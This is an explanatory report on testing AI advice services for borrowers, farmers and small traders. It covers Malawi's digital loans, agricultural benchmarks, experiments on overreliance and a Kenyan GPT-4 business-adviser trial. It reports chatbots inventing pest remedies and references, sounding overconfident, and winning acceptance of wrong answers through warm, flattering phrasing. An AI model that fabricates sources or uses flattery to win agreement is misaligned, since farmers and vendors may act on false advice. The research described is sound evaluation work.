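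The bank loan in the fifth row would cost her about 1,640 shillings for 30 days, compared with 11,000 shillings for the loan she is considering. To see this, she has to convert one rate into the other, which is much harder than taking a percentage. She could also ask for both costs in shillings, which would make the comparison easy.

A debt of 1,110,000 is the easiest error to spot and the least likely to cost the borrower money, because nobody would act on it. She actually makes a loss equal to 3% of what she borrowed. An error of only a few thousand shillings can make that loss look like a profit, and the answer would still be plausible.

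### When borrowers don't know the terms

Several of these checks require the merchant to know the terms of her loan, but many borrowers in Malawi did not know theirs. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studied a small loan that customers of the phone company Airtel could take out on their phones. It carried a 10% fee and was due after 15 days. Only 29% of borrowers knew the exact fee, about half knew when the loan was due, and fewer than half knew that there was a late fee. Customers paid back only 38% of the loans in full and on time, and another 47% in full but late. Some late payers had enough money in their accounts on the due date but didn't send it.

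The loans don't seem to have done much harm. Most customers could borrow only about $1.40 at first. Brailovskaya and colleagues compared people just above and just below the credit score needed for a loan and found no sign that access to the loans made people worse off. Those just above the cutoff were 12 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with their finances.

The researchers also tested a 15-minute lesson about the loan's costs, delivered through recorded messages in an IVR phone call. The lesson gave the late fee as 2.5%, following Airtel's published terms. The company was charging 12.5%, and another 10% after a further 15 days, but the researchers discovered this only when they saw the loan records. Borrowers whose loans were nearly due received a text message with the real fee. An assistant that looked up the official terms would have given the same wrong fee, and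 an accuracy test that used those terms as its answer key would have marked it correct. A customer could not have found the error by reading the terms, though a neighbour might have known the real fee.

J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*, a summary of the experiment by a network of poverty researchers, reports that 30% of a comparison group that got no lesson knew about the 10% fee. The lesson raised that share by 18 percentage points, but it had no clear effect on whether people repaid on time. Those who got the lesson borrowed slightly more, and over nine months they were 1.6 percentage points more likely to default at least once, compared with 19.7% in the comparison group. One likely reason is that many people had expected the loan to cost more. After the lesson, 67% of those who took it said the loan was cheaper than they had thought.

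Apart from the late fee, the lesson would have done well on an accuracy test, which checks only whether the information is correct. Similarly, the merchant may hear correctly that she will lose 3,000 shillings and borrow anyway, because an empty stall would drive away her regular customers. She may also hear "you will make 7,000" and ignore it because she never trusted the assistant.

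## Tests of answers about farming

Answers about farming are harder to mark than answers about a merchant's loan, which have one right answer once she knows the fee, the due date and her sale price. The right amount of urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, to put on rice varies from field to field, and the right day to apply it depends on the age of the crop. Advice about sprays also depends on the law, since a product that is legal in one country may be illegal in the next. *AgriRegion* (Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) warns that advice can be sound in one region and disastrous in another. Answer keys also go out of date, because pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years.

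One wrong dose can ruin a farmer's crop even if the rest of the reply is perfect, while ten vague sentences about using fertiliser "as needed" only waste her time. But a multiple-choice exam, such as the agriculture part of *BhashaBench V1*, deducts the same mark for every wrong option, however dangerous.

### Turning expert answers into single facts

Digital Green, the non-profit behind the advisory app FarmerChat, devised a test that marks each fact in an answer separately. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green's staff built and used the test.

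The answer key starts with real questions from FarmerChat users. Software groups similar questions, and the team prioritizes the common ones, since about 20% of question types account for 70% of the traffic. A model drafts an answer, and one of four reviewers corrects it and adds local details, such as which formulation of a pesticide is approved in Bihar. The reviewers are extension workers, agronomists and farmer trainers with five to ten years of experience. They exclude any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or leaves out a required safety instruction. A second reviewer independently scores a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles disagreements.

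A language model then splits each corrected answer into single facts, each with one recommendation and the details a farmer needs to carry it out. It also merges duplicates and looks for conflicts, and serious conflicts go back to the experts. The study's 11,966 answers, all for Bihar, yielded 110,723 facts, about nine per answer.

To mark a model's reply, the scoring system, DG-EVAL, splits the reply in the same way and looks for facts with the same meaning, so "three weeks" matches "21 days". It then calculates four measures:

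- **Recall** is the share of the verified facts that appear in the reply.
- **Precision** is the share of the reply's facts that match a verified fact.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.
- **Contradictions** are facts in the reply that conflict with a verified fact, such as a different dose, or "do" in place of "do not".

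Singh and colleagues illustrate the method by splitting an answer about urea on rice into five facts: apply 120 kg per hectare, split it into two doses, give the first 21 days after transplanting, give the second at 45 days, and make sure the soil is moist. Suppose a model replies: "Give the urea in two doses, the first three weeks after transplanting. Use 300 kg per hectare in all. Spread it in the evening."

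| Fact in the reply | Verified fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two doses | Two doses | Match |
| First dose at three weeks | First dose at 21 days | Match |
| 300 kg per hectare | 120 kg per hectare | Contradiction |
| Spread it in the evening | None | No match |

The reply covers two of the five verified facts, so recall is 40%. Two of its four facts match, so precision is 50%, and F1 is about 44%. If the 300 kg dose were replaced with a harmless tip that isn't in the answer key, such as writing down the date, recall, precision and F1 would stay the same. Only the contradiction check distinguishes that harmless reply from the original, which gives two and a half times the right dose.

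### What Digital Green found

The team fine-tuned several models by training them further on questions paired with verified facts, then tested them on 1,197 questions kept out of the training. The table shows some of the results, with the number of training examples in brackets.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned (12,000) | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
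| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (130,000) | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

Fine-tuning on the experts' answers nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall but lowered its precision by 11 points. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had the highest precision because it gave very few facts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on a larger set of 62,000 examples, many of them machine-written, lowered its recall to 23.6%, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning.

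Part of the gain may come from the model learning what these particular reviewers like to include. The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini scored slightly lower than the original on two other measures that don't use the experts' facts. One checks claims against Wikipedia, which has little on rice farming in Bihar, so the drop may not mean much. In a blind comparison, four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer for 203 of 308 questions. They could not declare a tie, which may have exaggerated its lead.

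In answers to 200 pesticide questions, the researchers found about six contradictions from the original models and about three from the fine-tuned ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No more than two contradictions in any group involved a dose more than twice the recommended amount.

The fine-tuned systems in this comparison also used a second model to turn the list of facts into a friendly reply with safety precautions. The best of these second models raised the average safety score from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5. GPT-4o gave these scores, following instructions to reward replies for including precautions and referring the farmer to a local expert. The instructions did not include checking the dose against the verified facts, so a reply that recommended ten times the right dose could still have scored well if it told the farmer to wear gloves.

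The human reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less on practices, such as whether to use organic or chemical methods. Singh and colleagues attribute this disagreement to real differences between regions and approaches. The answer key is therefore most dependable on doses, where a mistake can do the most harm.

Digital Green developed the models, wrote the answer key and ran the test. The questions were in English. Most of the models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better. FarmerChat looks up documents with RAG, while the fine-tuned models answered without retrieving any. The results therefore don't measure the error rate of the service farmers use.

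### What low recall means for a farmer

With about nine verified facts per answer, recall of 26.2% means that a typical reply contained two or three of them. After fine-tuning, it contained four or five. Low recall means that a reply left out many of the verified facts, not that three-quarters of what the farmer hears is wrong. Precision also differs from accuracy, because true statements that the experts didn't include lower it. Counting contradictions comes closer to measuring errors, but it misses an invented remedy that doesn't conflict with anything in the answer key.

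The harm depends on which facts are missing. A farmer told to apply urea can notice that the answer gives no amount and ask for it. But if the assistant gives the right dose of an insecticide and leaves out the 14-day wait before harvest, she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Singh and colleagues argue that omitting a dose or a precaution is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation, so they accept lower precision in return for higher recall. Accepting lower precision makes sense for precautions, but not if one of the extra facts is a wrong dose.

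Full recall isn't always desirable. Nine facts are a lot to remember from a phone call, and a caller might be better off with the three that matter most. DG-EVAL's recall counts every verified fact equally, so an answer with those three scores no higher than an answer with any other three.

### Tests with much higher scores

The AIEP project produced two sets of questions and answers. Digital Green built the larger one, which held 5,000 expert-checked pairs for Bihar in English and Hindi by April 2025. Agronomists in Kenya and India helped write the smaller one, 114 pairs in English, drawing partly on 28,896 questions from users of the AIEP services. The project kept the smaller set private so it would not end up in models' training data.

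Collis and colleagues report that agronomists rated several models' replies to the smaller set on whether they were correct, comprehensive, relevant, practical and easy to understand. All the models received high marks, with no statistically significant differences between them. A language model used as a judge gave similar average ratings, but its ranking of the replies only partly matched the agronomists'. An automated judge may therefore be good enough for a rough assessment, but not for choosing between two good models.

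Scores are even higher on AI AgriBench, a test from the University of Illinois, where several systems scored above 95% for accuracy and more than half scored above 90%. More than 20 agronomy professionals reviewed nearly a thousand questions and answers based on American extension publications, and the organisers kept 416, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026). Participating organisations run the questions on their own systems and send in the replies, which three language models mark. Digital Green and the pesticide maker Bayer belong to the consortium behind the test.

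These results are compatible. A short, correct reply can earn high marks from an agronomist while omitting most of the facts in Digital Green's answer key. AI AgriBench also tests general agronomic knowledge in English, and its director says that real farmers' questions require more than that. The leading models probably know enough general agronomy to explain what urea does, but they may not know the approved dose of a particular product in Bihar or western Kenya.

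### Pesticides

An independent test in Bengali shows how much scores can fall when details have to be exact. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) drew questions and answers from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. For questions about treatments, a reply counted as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the source. The best of six models, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5, got 43.6% right from memory. Another 15.9% of its replies gave chemical details that the source didn't support.

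The researchers then gave each model the correct passage to read, as a RAG system would if its search worked perfectly. Gemini's score rose only to 51.7%, and 4% to 7% of replies across the six models still contained unsupported chemical details. Most of the remaining failures were omissions. The exact-match rule is strict, but a real service would also have to find the right passage.

Reza and colleagues also tested what models do when a question is unsafe or incomplete. Their fine-tuned model refused only one of 323 such questions, although 51 of them called for a refusal. Training it only on answers seems to have taught it to answer everything. For incomplete questions, the researchers ranked the missing facts by how well each separates the possible diagnoses. The crop came first, then the symptom, so if a farmer says only that leaves are turning yellow, the assistant should first ask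 what she is growing.

Experts don't always agree on what good pest advice is. In *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection*, Wyckhuys (2025) criticises Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in Kenya, for promoting insecticide-coated seeds and sprays that depart from global best practice. Farmers who used the service reportedly harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as before, so an agronomist concerned mainly with yields might mark the same advice as correct.

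In mid-2025, Wyckhuys asked the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek about non-chemical ways to control nine pests, diseases and weeds. Both got the broad trends right, but both also invented remedies or references. Their estimates of how well the same remedy works in the field were essentially unrelated. A farmer who checked one assistant against the other would often get a different number and have no way to tell which was better.

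A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when it draws on a real source. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, American weed scientists asked four chatbots about herbicides and suspected that outdated product labels on the internet had caused some of the errors. One of the scientists pointed out that the only label that counts is the one on the container.

No public test of pesticide advice in an African language seems to exist. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) does cover Ghana and scores advice on 1,240 simulated cases for usefulness and compliance with policy.

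### Testing the whole service

Most of these tests give a model a typed question and mark its typed reply. In *Beyond the model*, published on the website of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too narrow. They recommend testing the model's knowledge and reasoning, the system as farmers experience it, and the process around it, including how the operator manages risks and uses human experts. They also want results broken down by gender and social group, because a service can score well on average but work badly for women or for people who read little.

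The main example is an app from Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone. Users had trouble finding the buttons for temperature, prices and language because they tapped the text labels instead of the icons. A farmer who can't find the language button may never hear an answer she understands, even if the model scores well on tests.

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate how useful transcripts of farmers' questions would be for answering them. Even with the best recogniser for each language, 18.4% of transcripts in Hindi, 11.9% in Telugu and 21.9% in Odia, a language of eastern India, were rated unusable. A model with access to every verified fact would still fail these farmers unless it asked them to repeat their questions. Telugu had about twice the word error rate of Hindi but a smaller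 share of unusable transcripts, although GPT-4o may not have judged the languages equally well.

Testing the whole service costs more, and when an answer is wrong, the final reply alone doesn't show which step failed. Kpodo and colleagues still regard tests of the model as the foundation. An operator could combine model tests with whole-service tests by recording farmers' spoken questions, having agronomists mark the answers the farmers hear, and keeping the transcript and retrieved passage from each call to trace errors. IFPRI has run structured tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya, but Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that the results will appear only once the analysis is complete.

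## Laboratory experiments and surveys on overreliance

A wrong answer about a loan or a spray costs the user money only if she acts on it. To find out how often people act on wrong answers, researchers deliberately include some in experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI's answer that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and may then change her own. Psychologists had already used this design to study how people take advice from each other.

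### Measuring reliance

Ibrahim and colleagues describe three common measures of reliance. The simplest is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, but it also counts people who would have given the same answer without help. The switch fraction excludes them by counting only how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. For example, a trader might expect a bag of maize to sell for 4,000 shillings, then settle on 4,600 after the assistant predicts 5,000. She has moved 600 of the 1,000 shillings between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.6.

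An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved partway toward the AI's figure or that three people in ten adopted it outright. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) recruited more than 1,100 online workers and concluded that people first decide whether to heed a suggestion, then how much to change their answer. Participants' beliefs about whether people or AI did better at the task affected whether they heeded a suggestion. Once they heeded one, they used it in much the same way whether it came from an AI or from other people.

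None of these measures shows whether following the AI was a good idea. For that, researchers have to count accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones separately. If an assistant answers eight of ten questions correctly, a vendor who accepts everything gets eight right and overrelies twice. A more suspicious vendor who rejects both wrong answers and two of the right ones gets only six right if she has no better answers of her own. She is better off only if the two wrong answers would have harmed her more than the two right ones would have helped.

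Overreliance is harder to count with chatbots because a farmer can follow an answer's advice on dose but ignore its advice on timing, or decide after five questions without knowing which reply persuaded her. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes, and counting it as overreliance when someone relies on the AI and doesn't get the result they wanted. That definition would include a farmer who follows good advice but loses her beans to drought. Most experiments avoid these problems by using short questions with known answers, which also makes them less like real conversations.

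### Confident wording in five languages

A wrong answer can be more dangerous when the assistant sounds sure of it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. The prompts asked for a phrase showing how sure the model was, because models rarely add one unprompted. Fluent speakers then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak ("I think"), moderate ("it is most likely") or strong ("I am 100% sure"). Agreement among the raters was only fair to moderate, so even people who share a language often differ on how sure a phrase sounds.

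To see how people respond to such phrases, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Because participants never saw an answer, they had to judge mostly by the wording.

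| Language | Confident answers from GPT-4o that were wrong | Confident answers people relied on | Estimated chance of relying on a wrong one | How people read hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7.5% | (baseline) |
| French | 16% | 55% | 8.7% | About as in English |
| German | 15% | 62% | 9.5% | About as in English |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 11.7% | Relied on them more than in English |
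| Mandarin | 18% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The estimated chance is the error rate multiplied by the reliance rate. Nobody observed it directly, and the two rates come from different questions.

GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, but the same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers routinely soften what they say. This weakened the protection that frequent hedging should have given them. In Mandarin, GPT-4o sounded certain 80% of the time, and the models produced so few hedges that the researchers left Mandarin out of the reliance test.

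Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't change how people interpret confident phrases. Cheap services may also run small models, and the smallest in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong in 38% of its confident English answers and 77% of its confident German ones. There seem to be no comparable figures for Swahili, Kikuyu or Hindi. A developer who translates "I think" into Kikuyu therefore can't assume a farmer will understand the same degree of doubt. Leaving such phrases out doesn't help either, because people tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on one that claims to be certain.

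### Who checks an answer

Rathi's participants could say they would look up an answer without having to do it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded what people did. Its 199 participants answered six hard factual questions with the help of a chatbot, whose first answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

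Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Of the participants, 82 consulted non-AI websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sites. How often people checked did not detectably differ between the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

Visiting more of these websites didn't make people more accurate either. One reason may be that the researchers chose the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a search was likely to turn up pages that repeated it. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but several sources name Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. In terms of the cost-benefit account, people were spending effort on checks that had little chance of catching the error. A farmer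 who checks an assistant's answer with a neighbour has the same problem if the neighbour has heard the same rumour.

People who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other tools as a way to check answers. But individuals did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the result may only mean that people who use several AI tools are better at this kind of question.

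People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who felt more familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept a wrong answer about it, although hardly anyone claimed to know these topics well. Those who knew terms such as "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

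Some participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no clear effect on checking or accuracy, but it roughly doubled the odds that people chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress the danger of agreeing with wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. That would still be a risk for a farmer who has no other way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

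### Evidence, explanations and reasons

People may check more when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 native English speakers eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, gave a certainty score, and was right half the time. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, others read one of the AI's certainty, and the rest got no explanation. All participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

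Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change these rates. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Explanations partly replaced the evidence, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one.

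Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show that evidence reduces overreliance. The researchers told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Even so, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Some found documents with statistics more credible, although they couldn't see who had published the documents. Precise figures in a spoken answer might make it seem more credible to a farmer too.

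An older remedy, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the AI's advice by requiring them to commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied it in 2021, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to overrely. Later designers have proposed systems that present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Others have added an extra click or a disclaimer, or had the chatbot begin with "I'm not sure, but...".

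Cognitive forcing that asks users for their own answer first would suit some questions better than others. A vendor can say what she expects a loan to cost before she hears the assistant's answer, and would then notice an extra zero, but a farmer who has never seen a pest before has no first answer to give. Experiments that measure how often people switch to the assistant's answer also ask for their own answer first, so they may make people more careful than they would be at home.

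*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people considered ChatGPT's moral advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but followed it no more often. It also found evidence that people considered the advice plausible because they had followed it, rather than the reverse. If so, a farmer who is asked why she trusted an answer may give a reason she thought of afterwards.

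Reasons do affect which adviser people choose. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots gave advice on each. When people chose which one they would ask, they picked as follows:

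| Chatbot's recommendation | Chatbot's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Against what the person's values favour | From the person's own values | 40% |
| What the person's values favour | From the person's own values | 31% |
| What the person's values favour | From a competing value | 29% |

The preference for the dissenting chatbot faded when people chose a chatbot for new tasks. They chose no chatbot in 12% of choices about consulting one, and in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

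"Right" advice here means advice that fits a person's values, and nobody had to follow it, so these results have little bearing on wrong doses or wrong loan costs. They do suggest that an assistant could appeal to a farmer by mentioning things she cares about, such as her children's school fees, even while recommending something she would otherwise have turned down.

### Evidence from Indonesia, India and Germany

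In *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 811 speakers of 70 Indonesian languages in late 2024. Of these, 86.7% knew that tools such as digital assistants can be wrong, but only 46.2% regularly checked the tools' output. At least 40% therefore knew about the errors and still didn't check regularly, so another warning would give them no new information.

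Among the people who checked regularly, 48.3% had asked such tools about a health problem, compared with 19.5% of the rest. People may check more once they start asking about serious matters, or those who don't check may keep to trivial questions. The sample also differs considerably from the farmers and vendors discussed here. The researchers recruited people online through contacts among teachers, journalists and universities, and more than four in five respondents had a university education. Respondents described their own habits, and the researchers did not record their actual behavior.

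Community health workers in rural India are closer to these users. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on communication training for them, describes earlier research in which they were open to AI tools, knew little about them and often treated their output as infallible. Even simple pictures explaining an AI's prediction led to widespread misunderstanding. Narrative explanations were more popular than plain information, but they led to uncritical reliance in the most ambiguous cases. *ASHABot* (2024), a paper on a chatbot for the same workers, cites similar findings about people in general who have little digital experience.

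Users don't always defer to AI advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), which reports an experiment in urban India, cites research in which users weighed a chatbot's credibility and whether its advice suited their situation before accepting it. Farmers can also hold an AI tool to a higher standard than a human adviser. In autumn 2024, 250 German farmers answered questions about tools that advise on spraying wheat with fungicide. Most would consider an AI tool only if it outperformed a human adviser by 11% to 30%. But these were stated intentions, and German farmers can usually get a human adviser, while most smallholders in Kenya or Bihar never meet one.

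No published experiment seems to compare how farmers, traders or people with limited literacy respond to deliberately wrong answers from an AI and from a person. Researchers couldn't ethically do this with spray doses, but they could use harmless questions. For example, they could ask a trader to guess the price of beans at a market two towns away, then play her a wrong figure in either the assistant's voice or an extension worker's. They would pay her for accuracy and correct the figure before she left. The weight of advice would show which voice moved traders' guesses further.

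### From the laboratory to the market stall

Most participants in these experiments could read well, had internet access, were paid little and lost nothing of their own if they were wrong. Yazan and colleagues, for example, offered a bonus of 10 pence a question. A farmer choosing a spray or a vendor taking a loan could behave quite differently.

Some features of the experiments probably made participants more careful than these users would be. In both the chatbot and the fact-checking experiments, the AI was wrong half the time. Someone who catches two errors in the first four answers has reason to doubt the fifth, while a farmer whose assistant is wrong once in twenty answers may go months without noticing a mistake. Participants also had a search button or the evidence on screen, so they could check an answer without travelling or asking anyone. The farmer hears a reply once, usually as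 a plain statement, and may have to pay for a bus ride or admit her confusion to a neighbour to get a second opinion.

Other differences would make a farmer more cautious. Following the AI in an experiment takes one click, but a farmer has to buy a spray to follow advice about it. If she doesn't have the money, she will ignore the advice whether it is right or wrong. She also risks her own crop, and in the maze studies people overrelied less when more money was at stake. Warren's participants had five minutes for each claim, while a farmer can often wait a day and talk to her family. She also knows her own field far better than online workers know the history of mirror tests, so she will reject some wrong answers that would fool an outsider.

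On familiar matters, such as the price of her stock, she may well do better than the participants. The laboratory figures are more likely to understate how often she would follow a wrong answer about an unfamiliar pest or a loan with compound interest, especially if she has to decide the same day.

The share of wrong answers she would follow is uncertain, and it greatly affects how often she would be misled. If 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong and she follows 36% of those, the rate found in the fact-checking experiment, she acts on a wrong answer about once in 56 questions. If she follows all of them, she does so once in 20.

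## Field trials with business owners

A wrong answer in a laboratory experiment costs the participant a few pence at most. To measure how AI advice affects real businesses, researchers give an assistant to randomly chosen owners and compare their sales and profits with those of the other owners. The first such trial in a developing economy took place in Kenya in 2023, and it still seems to be the only one with published results on profits.

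### A GPT-4 adviser for 640 Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 640 business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The owners sold food or clothes, kept poultry, or ran cybercafes and other small businesses. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for about a year. Monthly profits averaged about 19,550 shillings, but ranged from less than 2,650 for the bottom 5% of owners to more than 55,000 for the top 5%.

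The researchers gave 322 of the owners free use of a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were to learn about the owner's business and then offer three to five easy, affordable strategies in a numbered list. An owner who wanted to know more about the third strategy could type "3".

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Few people read such guides, and only one owner in the whole trial later mentioned them. Mehmood (2024) found a similar lack of interest in business training sent by text message, and that training had no lasting effects. The guides were therefore almost no help. But because both groups received something, owners with the assistant were less likely to report better results just to please the researchers.

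Before owners with the assistant started using it, the researchers told them that its advice might be incorrect or unhelpful and that they should think carefully about what to follow. The researchers also encouraged them to describe their situation in detail, so that a sugarcane farmer, for example, would mention a two-acre plot and a drought instead of just asking how to make more money.

The researchers surveyed all the owners three times before the trial and four times in the roughly two months after it began. In each survey, owners reported their sales and profits for the past week and the past month, and the researchers combined these four figures into one index. About 97% of owners completed every survey. Nobody checked the reported figures against written accounts.

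### Who gained and who lost

Low performers were owners whose index was below the median before the trial, and high performers were those above it. The table shows the assistant's effect on each group. The standard deviation measures how widely results vary between owners, and lets sales and profits be compared on one scale. The ranges come from a 2024 working paper by Otis and colleagues, and the percentages and p-values come from the published version. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect.

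| Group | Published result | Working-paper estimate, in standard deviations (95% range) | p-value, corrected for several tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | No detectable effect | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.32 |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | 0.02 |
| High performers | Possibly over 15% better | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | 0.09 |
| Gap between high and low performers | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) | 0.02 |

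Low performers who had the assistant did "nearly 10% worse" than low performers who had the guides. An owner who would have made 10,000 shillings a month with the guides would have made a little over 9,000 with the assistant. She may not have noticed the loss, because she could still have earned more than before. Average profits rose in both halves of the trial, from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings a month among owners with the guides.

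Differences between subgroups are often due to chance, because researchers who split a sample in enough ways will eventually find one. Otis and colleagues reduced this risk by announcing in advance that they would compare low and high performers. They planned only two other splits, by gender and by how often owners already used ChatGPT, and neither showed a difference. This makes the loss among low performers fairly convincing, but the gain among high performers could still be due to chance.

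There are some reasons for caution. The results were weakest with another version of the index, also planned in advance, which the researchers now consider misleading because it gives too much weight to owners who reported earning nothing. The estimated gap has shrunk since the working paper, and nobody has yet repeated the trial. Two months is also a short time, and some of the loss may have been temporary, because an owner pays for an advertisement immediately but may gain customers only later.

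### Similar advice, different choices

Low performers used the assistant about as much as high performers, so low use doesn't explain why they lost out. About 87% of the owners who had access sent it at least one question. Among them, the median low performer sent nine messages and the median high performer eight. Both groups asked mostly about new business ideas, farming and money, and both received a median of 15 pieces of advice. When Otis and colleagues trained software to tell the two groups apart from their questions or from the answers they received, it did no better than guessing.

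The groups differed more in what they then did. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes high performers who made changes specific to their businesses. A cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Low performers more often followed generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising.

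The evidence for this comes from owners' descriptions of the changes they had made. The online appendix by Otis and colleagues gives the share whose descriptions mentioned discounts or advertising, adjusted for length:

| Owners | With the guides | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 41% | 53% |
| High performers | 55% | 50% |

The increase among low performers is statistically significant, but the decrease among high performers is not. High performers with only the guides mentioned discounts or advertising about as often as low performers with the assistant, so these tactics can't be bad for every business. They may hurt a shop with thin margins and help a busier one, or the low performers' losses may have had another cause. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers randomized who got the assistant but not who offered discounts.

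One high performer, a poultry keeper, bought chicks that the assistant had recommended and reported that birds that used to sell for 150 shillings now sold for 250 to 300. This owner also cut some prices slightly to compete. One low performer offered discounts on purchases above 1,000 shillings, made further offers above 1,500 and posted the goods on social media. Each of these steps is reasonable advice for some businesses.

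### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

The appendix includes two long conversations with the assistant. In one, a low-performing milk seller had raised prices after the supplier did and was losing customers. The assistant suggested explaining the increase, giving away small items such as tea leaves, and selling smaller quantities. When the seller asked more about flexible pricing, the assistant proposed a free litre for anyone who bought ten, and occasional "buy one get one free" offers.

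The seller never mentioned prices, and the assistant didn't ask, but suppose the seller buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60. Ten litres bring a profit of 100 shillings. If the seller gives away an eleventh litre, which costs 50 shillings, the profit falls to 50. The seller would then have to sell twice as much milk to earn the same profit. "Buy one get one free" would lose 40 shillings on every pair of litres, however many customers came.

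The conversation doesn't show whether the seller tried either offer. After the assistant suggested yogurt among other dairy products, the seller tried selling it and reported that it "didn't work". The assistant didn't ask why and went on to propose making cheese, delivering milk, selling desserts and running workshops on dairy foods such as homemade yogurt.

The other conversation is with a high performer who ran a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus. The assistant suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty programme and community events. The owner objected that a more distinctive menu would cost more to prepare and push prices beyond what low- and middle-income customers could pay. When the assistant recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers who might never return. The owner also tried a special meal, which brought in fair returns, and asked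 whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant recommended adding one or two dishes at a time.

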